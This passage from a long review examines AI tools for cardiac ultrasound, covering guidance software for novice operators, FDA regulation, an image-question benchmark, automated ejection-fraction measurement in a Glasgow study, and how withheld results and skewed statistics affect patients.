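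HeartFocus, a program made by the French company DESKi, separated diagnostic clips from poorer ones more sharply. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested it with nurses who had no ultrasound experience, at one centre in the United States and one in France. Several of the researchers work for DESKi. Experts rated as diagnostic 99.7% of the clips the program recorded automatically, 93.9% of those it saved as a best effort and 40.5% of those the nurses saved manually.

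Nurses presumably saved clips manually when the program couldn't find a good picture, so the 40.5% doesn't show how well they would do without guidance. The best-effort result is more useful, with experts accepting more than nine in ten of those clips. If the clips had fallen short of the program's threshold, this again suggests that the threshold is stricter than the experts' own.

Kumar and colleagues cite the manufacturer's validation of UltraSight, which found a correlation of 0.82 between predicted quality and expert ratings. This suggests that the program ranks images much as experts do, but it does not show that the program and the experts would accept the same images.

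### The device class created in 2020

Caption Health applied to the FDA in August 2019 through the De Novo process, which is for devices with no predecessor on the market. The agency granted the request on 7 February 2020 and created a category called "radiological acquisition and/or optimization guidance system". The FDA's *Product Classification* defines this as a device that helps people acquire or improve images by analysing an imaging system's output and giving the operator feedback. Ridley reported in *FDA recognizes AI-based image acquisition software* that the agency saw it as a new type of computer aid, separate from programs that detect or diagnose disease.

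The devices are in Class II, the FDA's middle level of risk. Their makers have to meet a set of requirements called special controls. The evidence must include:

- a technical description of the software and hardware, with their limitations
- a report on laboratory testing
- a report on clinical performance that measures the quality of the images and how useful they are for diagnosis, with representative users and patients under realistic conditions
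- a discussion of how far the results generalise and of the risks that arise from the way people use the device
- a plan stating which future changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and how the maker will test the others
- a training programme, with a usability report showing that it works

To meet the rules on clinical performance, a maker can use a trial in patients, an accepted simulator that reproduces the variety of real patients, or a comparison with a closely related device whose performance is established. It has to justify the choice in light of the risk. The special controls do not require a comparison with unguided novices or proof that patients receive more accurate diagnoses.

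The labelling must describe the intended patients and users, the recommended training and any equipment the software needs. It must give full instructions, summarise the test results, explain how to keep the patient's exposure to ultrasound as low as reasonably achievable, and warn that only qualified medical professionals may interpret the images. Caption Guidance's label goes further by making users responsible for image quality. The software's quality meter assists the operator, but a qualified professional must check that each image is suitable for the measurement in question.

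The agency's list of health risks reflects this division of work. It covers software failures and operators who don't follow the guidance, which can lead to delays, longer exams and unnecessary procedures. The list omits wrong diagnoses from images that the meter wrongly accepted, presumably because the professional who reads the images is supposed to catch the poor ones. This check is less reliable for foreshortening than for blur, because a foreshortened image can look clear.

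Some of the tests were also easy to pass. In a usability study at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, doctors, nurses, medical assistants and others tried to record ten views of one volunteer. They passed if the program automatically recorded at least one view, and everyone did. The program automatically recorded 76% of the views on average, which is more informative, but a test on one volunteer is weak evidence of how it would perform on patients who are hard to scan.

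The FDA also agreed in advance to a plan for updating the network. Caption Health could test the changes covered by the plan in the laboratory and in small feasibility studies, without repeating the nurse trial. This makes improvements quicker to release, but the 2020 results may not apply exactly to later versions.

Makers of similar products can now use a simpler process, called 510(k), by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Healthcare Dive reported at the time that the authorisation set a precedent for such applications. The FDA (2025) cleared a later Caption Health program, Cardiac Guidance, through this process in January 2025. UltraSight received its first clearance in 2023, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, and Innolitics lists another in December 2025.

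### Nine novices and 954 images

Two 2026 studies tested novices using UltraSight's program. *Artificial intelligence in breaking the learning curve for echocardiography* (Schissel, Trotzky and colleagues, 2026) describes nine novices who had eight hours of training and then used a guided handheld scanner to record six views in each of 159 patients. Three experts who did not know who had made the scans graded the 954 images from 1 to 5, and gave 97.7% of them at least a 3, the threshold for diagnosis.

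UltraSight (2026) announced the results as an "UltraSight Study". According to the company, the nine novices were nurses and medical students at three academic medical centres, and all of them reached diagnostic quality on their first independent scan.

The study is good evidence that trained novices can record adequate images with guidance. About 22 of the 954 images were inadequate, far fewer than in the Caption Guidance trial, but the two programs can't be ranked on these figures because the views, patients and graders were different. The study also had no unguided group, so it can't show what the guidance added to a day of training.

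Patients with a higher body mass index (BMI) had slightly worse images. The average score was 4.40 at a BMI of 18 to 24, 4.12 at 25 to 29 and 4.07 above 30, a statistically significant effect (p = 0.003). Schissel and colleagues emphasise that every group's average was above 3, but some images in a group could still have failed. If 10% of the images in the highest BMI group had scored 2 and the rest had averaged 4.3, the group's average would still be 4.07. In its announcement, UltraSight says that quality stayed high regardless of age, sex and heart disease, but does not mention BMI.

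The experts could rule out a weakly pumping left ventricle in 99.4% of cases and thickened heart muscle in 98.7%. The figures were lower for areas of the wall that moved abnormally (80.7%) and for an enlarged atrium (86.6%). A score of 3 therefore doesn't make an image adequate for every purpose. A reader needs to see the border of each part of the wall to detect abnormal movement, which can be a sign of a heart attack.

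An earlier study of UltraSight found a similar gap between visual assessment and measurement. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, images from novices and expert sonographers led to the same diagnostic conclusion in 83% to 96% of cases, depending on the question, while measurements were possible in about 83%.

Novices may also keep improving for much longer than a one-day course suggests. *Decentralized community-based hub-intermediary-spoke model for rapid cardiac ultrasound triage*, a 2026 study of community screening for heart failure, followed four novice sonographers after four weeks of training. They recorded all three required views within ten minutes in 88.0% of about their first 400 cases and 92.2% of later cases. The time limit made this a harder test than grading images from an unhurried scan.

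### Students, a reading program and an expert

The second study extended the testing from images to diagnosis. In *Smarter FoCUS*, Kane, Borgeson and colleagues (2026) had people with no clinical or imaging experience scan 496 adults referred for an echocardiogram. The operators, described as students in Hodson's *Peer-Reviewed Study* (2026), had four hours of training. UltraSight guided them as they used a Philips handheld scanner, and a scan typically took four minutes.

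A separate program from the Mayo Clinic then checked the images for an EF below 40%. If it classified the heart as normal, nobody reviewed the scan. If it found an abnormality or couldn't interpret the images, an expert read them. Experts reviewed 15.1% of the scans, or about 75.

This workflow includes a quality gate. The program could interpret 95.0% of the scans, so about 25 of the 75 scans sent to an expert were sent because it couldn't interpret the images, and about 50 because of a suspected weak heart. Experts could interpret 97.4% of all the scans. If the scans they couldn't interpret were all among those 25, they could interpret about 12 that the program couldn't. Sending a poor scan to an expert is therefore better than discarding it, though about half of these patients would still need another scan.

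The researchers compared the results with a full echocardiogram. The two-step process identified 96.2% of patients with an EF below 40% and correctly cleared 95.4% of the others. Of the patients it flagged, 54.3% had a low EF.

These percentages seem to leave out the scans that experts couldn't interpret. They fit a group of 483 patients, 97.4% of 496. In that group, the process would have found 25 of 26 patients with a low EF and wrongly flagged 21 of the other 457. But 28 patients in the whole study had a low EF, so the other two probably had unreadable scans. A clinic that sent everyone with an unreadable scan for a full echocardiogram would not miss those two. If it treated unreadable scans as normal, the process would find 25 of 28, or 89%.

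The sensitivity is also uncertain because there were so few affected patients. If the count was 25 of 26, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to almost 100%.

Munir, Cai and Cai (2026), in *Generalizability and validation considerations in AI-guided novice focused cardiac ultrasound*, object that the researchers chose the reading program's threshold in the same 496 patients they tested it on, to catch as many low EFs as possible. A threshold usually performs better on the people used to choose it than on new ones. Kane and colleagues did run a second study, on 344 people, in which sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 99.4%. That is reassuring, but if low EF was as common as in the first study, only about 19 of those people had it, and detecting all 19 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 82%.

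Kane and colleagues suggest using the process for low-cost screening. Everyone in the first study already had a reason for an echocardiogram, and 5.6% had an EF below 40%. If only 1% of a screened population had an EF that low, about 17% of the people flagged would have a low EF, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. The other 83% would need a full echocardiogram to rule it out.

The study provides much stronger evidence about diagnosis than expert ratings of adequacy do, because its reference was a separate and better scan. But it tested the guidance, reading program and expert together, and no students scanned without UltraSight, so it can't show whether the quality feedback made the diagnoses more accurate. The patients' BMI ranged unusually widely, from 17 to 56, but the published summary gives accuracy only for the whole group.

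### Studies with an unguided comparison

The Stanford trial did include an unguided group. It lent handheld scanners to 38 medical residents, some with UltraSight and some without, and 33 completed the final test. Kumar and colleagues found that, on that test, residents who had practised with guidance recorded five views in about two and a half minutes, compared with nearly four and a half for the others. Their images were also better, with a median total score of 15 out of 25, compared with 11. The difference was large for the apical four-chamber view, where the medians were 3 and 1 on a five-point scale.

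The residents took the test on a different make of scanner, without UltraSight, so the trial measured what they had learned from practising with guidance rather than how much live guidance helps during a scan. The effect is surprisingly large given that each resident had used the borrowed scanner only about five times. The only test subject was easy to scan, so the result may not hold for heavier patients.

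Other comparisons give mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users* (2026) found that AI improved image quality only for experienced users. It also cites two randomised studies of medical students who practised with AI guidance instead of receiving standard teaching. In one, the AI-guided students recorded better apical images but took longer. In the other, their images were no worse than those of students taught the usual way. Experienced users may benefit more because they can make the small movements that the program suggests, while beginners may tilt the probe too far and lose the image.

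Two studies that compared assisted and unassisted scans in hospital patients come closer to medical decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Point-of-Care Ultrasound*, a 2026 review, describes one by Dadon and colleagues, in which nine medical students scanned 88 patients on a cardiology ward. The students' own estimates of EF agreed only fairly well with a full echocardiogram. Agreement was substantial when they used an AI tool that calculated EF, which gave a result for 82 of the patients. The improvement came from automated measurement, not from a quality meter.

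The other study, *The effect of AI-assisted bedside echocardiography on inpatient care* (Frydman, 2026), looked at whether doctors changed a patient's treatment after the scan. Physicians without formal training scanned 110 inpatients in the first two months, then another 171 in the next four months with a program that gave feedback on the images and interpreted them. The scan led to a change in care for 20% of patients without the program and 32% with it (adjusted odds ratio 1.87, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 3.32).

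Doctors reported new findings in 34% of patients without the program and 43% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The share of patients who had a full echocardiogram in hospital fell from 43% to 27%, which saves time and money if the bedside scans were right but is dangerous if they were wrong. The study did not randomly assign patients, and the doctors had two more months of practice by the time they used the program. As in the other studies, the design can't separate the effect of the quality feedback from that of the automated reading.

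### Asking a language model about the image

The guidance programs above each show a meter and a set of movements that their developers chose. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, could in principle explain why an image is poor or assess whether it is good enough to measure EF. EchoVQA, the May 2026 collection that sorts images by whether EF can be measured, tests this ability. It contains 14,299 still images and 74,819 questions with answers.

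The questions cover which view the image shows, which chambers are visible, how good the image is, whether someone could estimate EF from it, and how to move the probe to improve it. Most images come from public collections of hospital scans. Bellos added images of only 12 people, taken with two handheld scanners.

Experts sorted the images into categories and wrote example questions and answers for each category. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote versions for individual images, and four experts checked and corrected all of them. The answer about ejection fraction therefore depends largely on the category an expert chose.

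Bellos trained a small set of additional components for an existing language model and compared the result with four other models. On questions with a fixed answer, such as yes or no, the new model was right 90.4% of the time and the others between 70.6% and 86.9%. On open questions, it scored 60.2% and the others 54.4% to 56.0%.

The test provides little evidence about general models used without extra training. Bellos used only one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4V from 2023, and it has no EchoVQA score. The language model underlying Bellos's own system also dates from 2023, so newer models could do much better.

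Bellos also combined the five subjects in each score, so a model could reach 90.4% by naming views almost perfectly and still make many mistakes about whether EF can be measured. The paper doesn't give the share of yes and no answers either, so it is unclear how well a model would score by always choosing the more common one.

The score for open questions is a poor measure of advice about the probe because it counts how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer. If the correct advice is to rotate the probe slightly clockwise and the model writes "counterclockwise", nearly all the words match, but the operator would turn the probe the wrong way. The reference advice is also a guess from a still image, checked by experts. Nobody followed EchoVQA's advice on a patient to see whether the picture improved, whereas Caption Guidance's developers could compare its suggestions with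 the ideal probe pose for each view.

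## Glasgow: software that withholds a result

A program that measures EF can leave the result blank when it can't measure an image reliably. This avoids reporting a wrong number, but someone still has to find out how well the patient's heart is pumping. A Glasgow study of ordinary referrals shows how many people this affects, and is the source of the 61% yield for handheld scans that Heo and colleagues cite.

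### Two scans for each patient

Campbell, Petrie and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients*, describe 867 people whose general practitioners suspected heart failure. The patients attended five outpatient sites between January and August 2021. The researchers excluded people who already had a heart failure diagnosis or did not consent, but they did not exclude anyone because of poor images.

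Many of the patients were probably hard to scan. Their median age was 77 and their median BMI was 31. A third had a history of atrial fibrillation, and 14% had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

An accredited sonographer or cardiologist scanned each patient twice in one visit, first with a handheld Philips Lumify and then with a full-size GE machine. Us2.ai, a program from a Singapore company of the same name, analysed both recordings without human help. Two laboratory readers measured the handheld scans. The clinic's sonographer and a laboratory reader measured the GE scans. The table shows how often each reported an EF.

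| Scan | Software | Human readers | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld | 61% | 83% and 69% | 76% |
| Full-size | 77% | 72% and 81% | 77% |

On the full-size machine, the software reported an EF as often as people did. It reported one less often than people did on the handheld scans, which the laboratory readers rated much lower for image quality. The device may not explain the whole drop, because the same person made both scans, always with the handheld first, and may have got better images the second time.

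Nobody in the study received a contrast agent, because the software had not been trained on contrast images. Campbell and colleagues cite estimates that 10% to 15% of patients need contrast for a reliable EF, so some of the missing results were to be expected with any reader.

### How the software decides

Us2.ai checks both the images and the measurements it makes from them. In *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow*, Tromp, Bauer and colleagues (2022) explain that one network identifies the view in each clip and gives a probability for its answer. The program measures the clips with the highest probabilities. Confidence filters then label each measurement high or low confidence, and the program withholds the low-confidence ones. Other rules stop it from reading low-quality images.

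Innolitics (2025) describes a similar arrangement in its summary of a US filing for a later product from the company. A result reaches the report only if it passes a confidence threshold for image quality and another for measurement accuracy. The summary does not give the thresholds.

These checks amount to a quality gate, but high confidence doesn't guarantee a good image or a correct view. A network may assign a high probability to the four-chamber label even if the slice misses the apex, so that probability is weak protection against foreshortening.

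The software can also leave a result blank for reasons other than a filter rejecting the measurement. Tromp and colleagues had 217 recordings in which three people had all measured the peak speed of blood leaking through the tricuspid valve. The software gave no speed for 68 of them, and low confidence explained only about 12 of those gaps (18%). In the rest, the program presumably failed to find a suitable recording or to trace it. A doctor who sees only a blank can't tell these failures apart, though a missing view and a blurred one require different action.

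The version tested in Glasgow, 1.4.1, is now old. The FDA (2021) cleared Us2.v1 in July 2021, while the study was still enrolling patients, and the FDA (2024) cleared Us2.v2 in April 2024. A current version could have a higher yield, so the Glasgow percentages are better evidence about how withholding affects results than about how often the product withholds a result today.

### An accuracy of 93%

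The study's main question was whether the software could detect an EF of 40% or less on a handheld scan. The reference was the clinic sonographer's reading of the full-size scan. Campbell and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 0.95). Sensitivity, the share of low EFs that the software detected, was only 0.61 (0.42 to 0.78).

Both readings were available for 445 patients. The published rates and confidence intervals fit these counts:

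| Software's reading | Clinic EF 40% or less | Clinic EF above 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 19 | 19 |
| Above 40% | 12 | 395 |

The software was right in 19 + 395 = 414 of the 445 patients, or 93%. The number of patients with a clinic EF above 40% was also 414, so a program that classified every patient as normal would have had the same accuracy. The two accuracies match whenever half of the positive results are wrong, because the number of false alarms then equals the number of real cases found.

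Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 31 of the 445 patients (7%) had a low EF. The same problem affects the negative predictive value, the share of patients cleared by the software who really had an EF above 40%. Campbell and colleagues emphasise that it was 0.97, but 93% of all the patients had an EF above 40%, so a normal result cut the chance of a low EF from 7% to about 3%. That is useful, but the software would have reported an EF above 40% for 12 of the 31 patients whom the clinic most needed to find.

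The software is still much better than calling everyone normal. Its area under the curve was 0.96, which means it would give a randomly chosen patient with a low EF a lower reading than a randomly chosen patient without one about 96% of the time. But the 40% cutoff suited its readings badly. A clinic that sent everyone with a software EF below 45% or 50% for a full scan would probably miss fewer low EFs, but would have to do more full scans. Researchers would need to choose the new cutoff in one group of patients and test it in another.

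Some of the 12 misses may also be errors in the reference. The clinic sonographer and the laboratory reader differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points on the same full-size scans, so a patient whose true EF was 43% could easily have received a clinic reading of 39% and counted as a miss. To judge whether 0.61 is low for this task, one would need to know how sensitive a second human reader was against the same reference.

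Campbell and colleagues suggest that handheld scans with automated EF could replace some full scans, even for decisions about defibrillators and resynchronising pacemakers. They didn't test this. Those decisions depend on an EF cutoff of about 35%, and they report the software's diagnostic accuracy only for cutoffs of 40% and 50%.

### What "interchangeable" means

Campbell and colleagues also report that the software's EF was interchangeable with readings by people. They based this on the individual equivalence coefficient (IEC), which compares two kinds of disagreement:

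IEC = (Q_TR − Q_RR) / (Q_RR / 2)

Q_RR is the average squared difference between two people's readings of the same patient. Q_TR is the average squared difference between the software's reading and each person's. A negative coefficient means that the software's readings were closer to people's readings than people's readings were to each other.

If the average squared difference is 100 between the two people and 80 between the software and a person, the coefficient is (80 − 100)/50, or −0.40. The coefficient for EF on handheld scans was also −0.40 (95% confidence interval −0.60 to −0.16). Tromp and colleagues describe a coefficient of −0.25 as 25% less variability. Under the formula used in Glasgow, that coefficient would mean the average squared difference was 12.5% smaller, because the formula divides by half of Q_RR.

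The researchers decided in advance to call a measurement interchangeable if the top of the confidence interval was below 0.25. At that limit, the average squared difference between the software's measurements and people's would be 12.5% larger than the average squared difference between different people's measurements. For EF, the top of the interval was well below 0.25.

The test is easier to pass when people disagree a lot and when the software's readings fall between theirs. If one person measures an EF of 50% and the other measures 60%, a software reading of 55% is only 5 points from each, even if the true EF is 48%. A program that always landed exactly halfway between the two people would have a coefficient of −1.5, however wrong they both were.

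In Glasgow, one person's readings of the full-size scans were on average 6.5 points higher than the other's. Judging by the confidence interval, the differences had a standard deviation of about 10 points. The patients' EFs varied by only about that much, since most had normal hearts. On a rough estimate, a program that reported an EF of 60% for everyone would therefore have had a coefficient near zero. A coefficient around zero would thus prove little in this group, though the software did better than that.

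The result also depends on what is measured. On handheld scans, these measurements were not interchangeable:

| Measurement on handheld scans | IEC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of the full left ventricle | 0.61 | 0.16 to 1.21 |
| Volume of the emptied left ventricle | 0.18 | −0.18 to 0.63 |
| Width of the full left ventricle | 1.73 | 1.19 to 2.41 |
| Volume of the left atrium | 2.23 | 1.31 to 3.54 |

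Foreshortened handheld images are one possible explanation for the disagreement about volumes, since foreshortening can leave EF almost unchanged. But it would not explain the large disagreement about the ventricle's width, which people usually measure in a different view. The handheld results are less trustworthy for judging whether a ventricle is enlarged than for measuring EF.

### Interchangeable at every quality level

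The laboratory readers graded each scan as excellent, good, fair, poor or technically difficult. Campbell and colleagues found the software's EF interchangeable with the human readings at every grade, on both kinds of machine. This seems to conflict with the Trondheim archive study, in which the limits of agreement were almost twice as wide in the worst images as in the best.

The two results are compatible because the coefficient is a ratio, while the limits of agreement are in percentage points of EF. Suppose that in clear images people typically differ from each other by 8 points and the software differs from them by 7. The coefficient is (49 − 64)/32, or about −0.47. If poor images make both the people's and the software's readings much less dependable, doubling the differences to 16 and 14 points, the coefficient is (196 − 256)/128, still about −0.47.

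For the handheld scans, this comparison used human readings of images from the full-size machine. A patient who is hard to scan with one device is usually hard to scan with the other, so the argument still applies. When the researchers instead compared the software with two people reading the same handheld scans, the coefficient was similar (−0.34).

Interchangeability matters to a clinic deciding whether software can take over a reader's work. But it is a poor reason to ignore image quality, because a patient treated based on a blurred scan is affected by the size of the error, even if a person would have made a similar one.

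### The scans that are missing

To calculate the coefficient for the handheld scans, the researchers needed an EF from the software and one from each of two people for each patient. They had all three for only 410 of the 867 patients (47%). For the full-size machine, they had all three for 521 (60%).

The missing half of the patients were disproportionately those who were hard to scan. The clinic sonographer reported an EF for 72% of patients, or about 624. The software gave a handheld EF for 445 of those (71%), but for only about 84 of the other 243 (35%). The software was therefore much more likely to fail on a handheld scan when the sonographer had been unable to measure EF on a full-size machine. The "poor" and "technically difficult" categories in the comparison contain only those poor scans that all three readers could measure.

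This selection probably makes the software look more reliable than it would be if it measured everything. The researchers didn't show that withholding results made the published readings more accurate, because they didn't compare the low-confidence measurements with human readings. Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison in Trondheim by reporting errors before and after their outline check.

Accuracy figures can also leave out patients who received no result. In the full Glasgow group, 44 patients had a low EF, three of them judged by eye because the sonographer could not calculate it. The main comparison includes only about 31 of the 44. The software found 19 (43% of the 44) and cleared 12. The other 13 probably had no software reading, although the three judged by eye may have been left out for another reason.

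The software's yield depends on which scans researchers count. In Tromp and colleagues' validation, the same software measured EF in 91% of scans, but the images were of research quality and researchers counted only scans that all three laboratory readers had been able to measure. In Glasgow, the number of full-size scans that both people measured was between 521 and 624. Among patients whom both could measure, the software's yield was therefore at least 83% on the full-size machine and between 66% and 79% on the handheld. Counted in the same way, the software did about as well on the Glasgow full-size scans as in the laboratory.

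The validation also raises doubts about where to set the filters. When Tromp and colleagues turned them off for three Doppler measurements, the yield went up and the coefficient went down. A lower coefficient means closer agreement with people, yet they present this result as a reason to keep the filters and favour reliability over yield. Unless the paper misreports the direction of the change, the filters were rejecting measurements at least as good as those they accepted.

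### People decline poor scans too

It would be unfair to blame only the software for withholding results, because people do it too. In Glasgow, the clinic sonographer gave no EF for 28% of full-size scans, compared with 23% for the software. Withholding a result is sometimes the correct response to a poor image. Under Thomas and colleagues' rule, human readers should not report strain when too many segments are uninterpretable.

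Human readers also differ in how often they decline to measure a scan. On the same handheld scans, one laboratory reader gave an EF for 83% and the other for 69%, a difference of about 120 patients. The reader who measured more may have been more skilled or less cautious. The software gave an EF for 61%, but the other 39% can't simply be counted as failures, because there is no agreed point at which an image becomes unmeasurable.

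However, a sonographer who can't trace the ventricle can still help the patient. In three Glasgow patients, the clinic's staff recognised a low EF by eye when the full calculation was impossible. In the Vancouver group's handheld study, the expert could judge EF by eye in many more patients than the software could measure. A person can also turn the patient, give contrast or write in the report why the measurement is missing.

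When a program only withholds a result, someone else has to report the gap and arrange follow-up. The report should state that EF could not be measured and, if possible, why. A blank line among a dozen normal measurements is too easy to overlook. A named person or clinic then has to be responsible for the next step, with a time limit, because a patient with suspected heart failure may deteriorate while waiting.

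The cheapest next step is for an expert to read the same recording, as in the two-step process that Kane and colleagues tested with students. In Glasgow, one laboratory reader measured 83% of the handheld scans, more than the other did. If the clinic had sent that reader every scan the software declined, at most 17% of patients would have been left without an EF, compared with 39% with the software alone. Some of those patients would then need a full-size scan, contrast or an MRI.

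The number of missed patients depends heavily on what the clinic does when the software gives no result. If the clinic had given a full scan to everyone without a result, it could have found up to 32 of the 44 patients with a low EF: the 19 the software detected and the 13 who were not in the comparison. It would still have missed the 12 patients the software wrongly cleared. If it had treated "no result" as reassuring, it would have found 19.

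Withholding results means that more patients need a full scan. The software gave no result for 39% of the handheld scans, or about 338 patients, and flagged 8.5% of those in the comparison. At that rate, it would flag about 45 of all the patients with a reading, so about 380 of the 867 (44%) would need a full scan. The handheld test could spare the rest one, which is a considerable number but much smaller than a clinic would expect from the 93% accuracy figure alone. Trained staff made every scan in the study, and Campbell and colleagues think the yield would be lower with novice operators.

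### Yield at each level of quality

The Glasgow study gives a single yield for all scans, while a project led from Lithuania shows how yield changes with image quality. Karuzas, Ciampi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence implementation in automated heart chambers quantification during pharmacological stress echocardiography*, studied 240 patients at five centres in four countries. Doctors scanned them at rest and again after a drug that stresses the heart. A cardiologist chose the frames and traced the chambers, and a program called Ligence Heart measured the same frames. Several of the researchers work for Ligence, which makes the program.

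This is the full version of the study in which Kažukauskienė reported a yield of 45% for poor images. That figure is 5 out of 11 images, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 77%. Other yields in the project were lower. Under stress, the software measured the emptied ventricle in 6 of 16 poor two-chamber images (38%) and the right atrium in 10 of 32 (31%). At rest, it made no left ventricular measurements from poor four-chamber images, but there were only seven to attempt.

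Adding up all the published counts for the left ventricle, in both views, at rest and under stress, gives a steadier picture:

| Image quality | Measurements by the cardiologist | Measurements by the software | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 73 | 37 | 51% |
| Fair | 468 | 396 | 85% |
| Good | 679 | 649 | 96% |
| Optimal | 604 | 589 | 98% |

The largest drop is between fair and poor images. The difference between good and optimal is too small to matter in a clinic. The percentages are shares of the images that a cardiologist could measure, so even the 51% for poor images excludes those that neither the cardiologist nor the software could measure.

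Only 4% of the images were poor. The researchers had excluded patients with severe obstructive lung disease or a poor view of the heart at rest, and the cardiologist picked the frames. Poor scans were far more common in Norwich, where nobody selected the patients in this way. The project's overall yields for the left ventricle, between 83% and 98%, would therefore probably be lower in routine care.

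The software withheld half of the measurements from poor images, but the rest were still less accurate than those from optimal images. For the volume of the full ventricle in the two-chamber view, the average difference from the cardiologist at rest was 22 ml in poor images and 17 ml in optimal ones. Under stress, it was 20 ml and 14 ml. The poor groups contained only 5 and 12 images, so these comparisons are uncertain.

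EF was also less reliable than the volumes used to calculate it. The intraclass correlation with the cardiologist was 0.83 to 0.89 for most of the left ventricular volumes but 0.60 to 0.77 for EF. Errors in the volumes of the full and emptied ventricle can combine, so a program may pass a check on each volume and still give an inaccurate EF. A quality gate for EF should therefore be tested on EF.

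### Emergency department scans

Software can also keep giving answers on harder images but make more mistakes. *Complete AI-Enabled Echocardiography Interpretation With Multitask Deep Learning* (2025) describes PanEcho, a program that estimates 21 measurements and makes 18 kinds of diagnosis. The researchers developed and first tested it on 1.2 million videos from hospitals and clinics in the Yale New Haven system in Connecticut.

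The median area under the curve was 0.91 across the 18 diagnoses on new scans from the same system, and also 0.91 across the 15 diagnoses that could be tested on shortened scans with fewer views. It fell to 0.85 across 14 diagnoses on bedside scans from emergency departments. Given one patient with a condition and one without, the program would typically rank them the wrong way round 15% of the time on the bedside scans, compared with 9% on the others.

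Poorer images are a likely cause of this, because emergency doctors often scan quickly, with smaller machines and with patients who can't lie in the best position. Having fewer views probably doesn't explain it, because the program did well on the shortened scans. The patients and diagnoses tested also differed between the groups, and the study's summary doesn't separate results by image quality.

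The average error in EF was 4.2 percentage points at the Yale hospitals and 4.5 points at outside centres. These figures come from the main test groups and may not hold in the emergency department. The study's summary doesn't report yield, so PanEcho can't be compared directly with Us2.ai. Software that returns results for more scans may help more patients or mislead more of them, depending on how accurate it is on the scans for which another program would withhold a result.

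### Draft reports in AI ECHO INSIGHT

The newest trial, AI ECHO INSIGHT, tested AI on whole reports. Researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in California, randomly assigned scans from past patients to receive a draft report from AI, a sonographer or a cardiologist. Another cardiologist then corrected each draft without knowing its source. The results came out at the American Heart Association's conference in November 2026.

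According to *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* (O'Sullivan, 2026), cardiologists substantially changed 50.6% of the AI drafts and 49.7% of the human drafts. This met the trial's standard for showing that AI drafts were not meaningfully worse. If the trial reached its planned size of 1,200 scans, split equally among the three groups, the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 percentage points in favour of AI to 7 against it.

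The rates are high partly because a substantial difference in any one element makes the whole report "substantially different". Syfrah (2025), which reproduces the trial's registration, lists the elements, including EF, chamber size, valve disease and pressure on the right side of the heart.

Cardiologists took 4.6 minutes to finish an AI draft, compared with 8.5 minutes to produce a report without AI. Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, told O'Sullivan that a fairer comparison was with sonographers' drafts, which took 282 seconds to review, compared with 274 seconds for AI drafts. He also noted that AI did well at assessing the heart's pumping function but worse on aortic stenosis, where an underestimate could delay a valve replacement.

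It is less clear how the trial handles poor scans. Kaiser Permanente's *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting* lists congenital heart disease, implanted pumps, stress tests, scans through the oesophagus and limited echocardiograms as exclusions, but not poor image quality. In American practice, a "limited" echocardiogram usually means a short scan to answer one question, whereas in Norwich it meant that the images did not allow a complete assessment. Excluding limited scans would still remove some poor ones, since operators sometimes cut a scan short when they can't get usable views.

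Full scans with poor images could therefore enter the trial. The registration doesn't describe a flag to warn cardiologists about them, and neither it nor O'Sullivan's report describes what happened when the AI could not measure something. That matters for the main result because, if a cardiologist filled in an EF that the AI had left blank, the researchers could count it as either a substantial change or no change. The registered definition covers only differences between reports.

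Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, reports that the cardiologists could not tell AI drafts from human ones. This strengthened the trial's design by keeping opinions about AI out of the corrections. But in routine use, it would be a reason to add a warning about image quality, because a fluent draft based on a blurred scan may look just like one based on a clear scan, and a cardiologist trying to save time may not go back to the images.

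Like the earlier randomised trial of automated EF, this one counted changes to drafts that the cardiologists had already seen, so a wrong number that nobody corrected would count in the draft's favour. This is more likely with poor images, because the cardiologist has less evidence for overruling the draft. Comparing the change rates in good and poor scans would show whether the overall result hides a difference between them, but it would not solve this problem.

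### Who goes without a result

Software that withholds results for poor scans will do so more often for some groups of patients, because lung disease and, in most studies, a high BMI make the heart harder to see. Campbell and colleagues don't report the yield separately for these groups in their main results, though more than half of their patients were obese.

In Norwich, lung disease roughly doubled the odds of a poor scan. If it also doubled the odds that the software would withhold a result, then at Glasgow's overall rate of 39%, about 55% of patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease would get no result, compared with 37% of other patients. Patients with the disease are often breathless, which could be due to their lungs, their heart or both, so they particularly need a test that can show whether the heart is involved.

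The Glasgow figures show no sign that the software withheld results more often for patients with weak hearts. It gave a handheld EF for about 71% of all patients with a clinic EF and for at least 31 of the 44 (70%) whose clinic EF was low. This is reassuring, although the numbers are small and the comparison leaves out most of the patients whose hearts nobody could measure.

Withholding a result does little harm if the patient promptly gets a better scan. It does more harm if clinics use the handheld test to shorten the waiting list. People who are easy to scan would then get an answer on the day, while those who are heavier or have lung disease would still have to wait. Their wait might also become shorter, because fewer people would need a full scan, but that depends on whether the health service keeps its full-scan appointments or cuts them to save money.

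Lowering the software's threshold would make the yields more equal but give the patients who are hardest to scan the least reliable numbers. A better approach is to book a full scan from the start for people whose earlier scans were poor, and to publish yield and accuracy by BMI, lung disease and sex. Ethnicity should be included as well, since 98% of the Glasgow patients were white.

Campbell and colleagues see particular promise for automated handheld scans in parts of the world that lack full-size machines and expert readers. A withheld result is also hardest to remedy in those places. A patient in Glasgow whose handheld scan failed had a full-size scan a few minutes later, but a patient at a clinic with only the handheld device might go home with no measurement.
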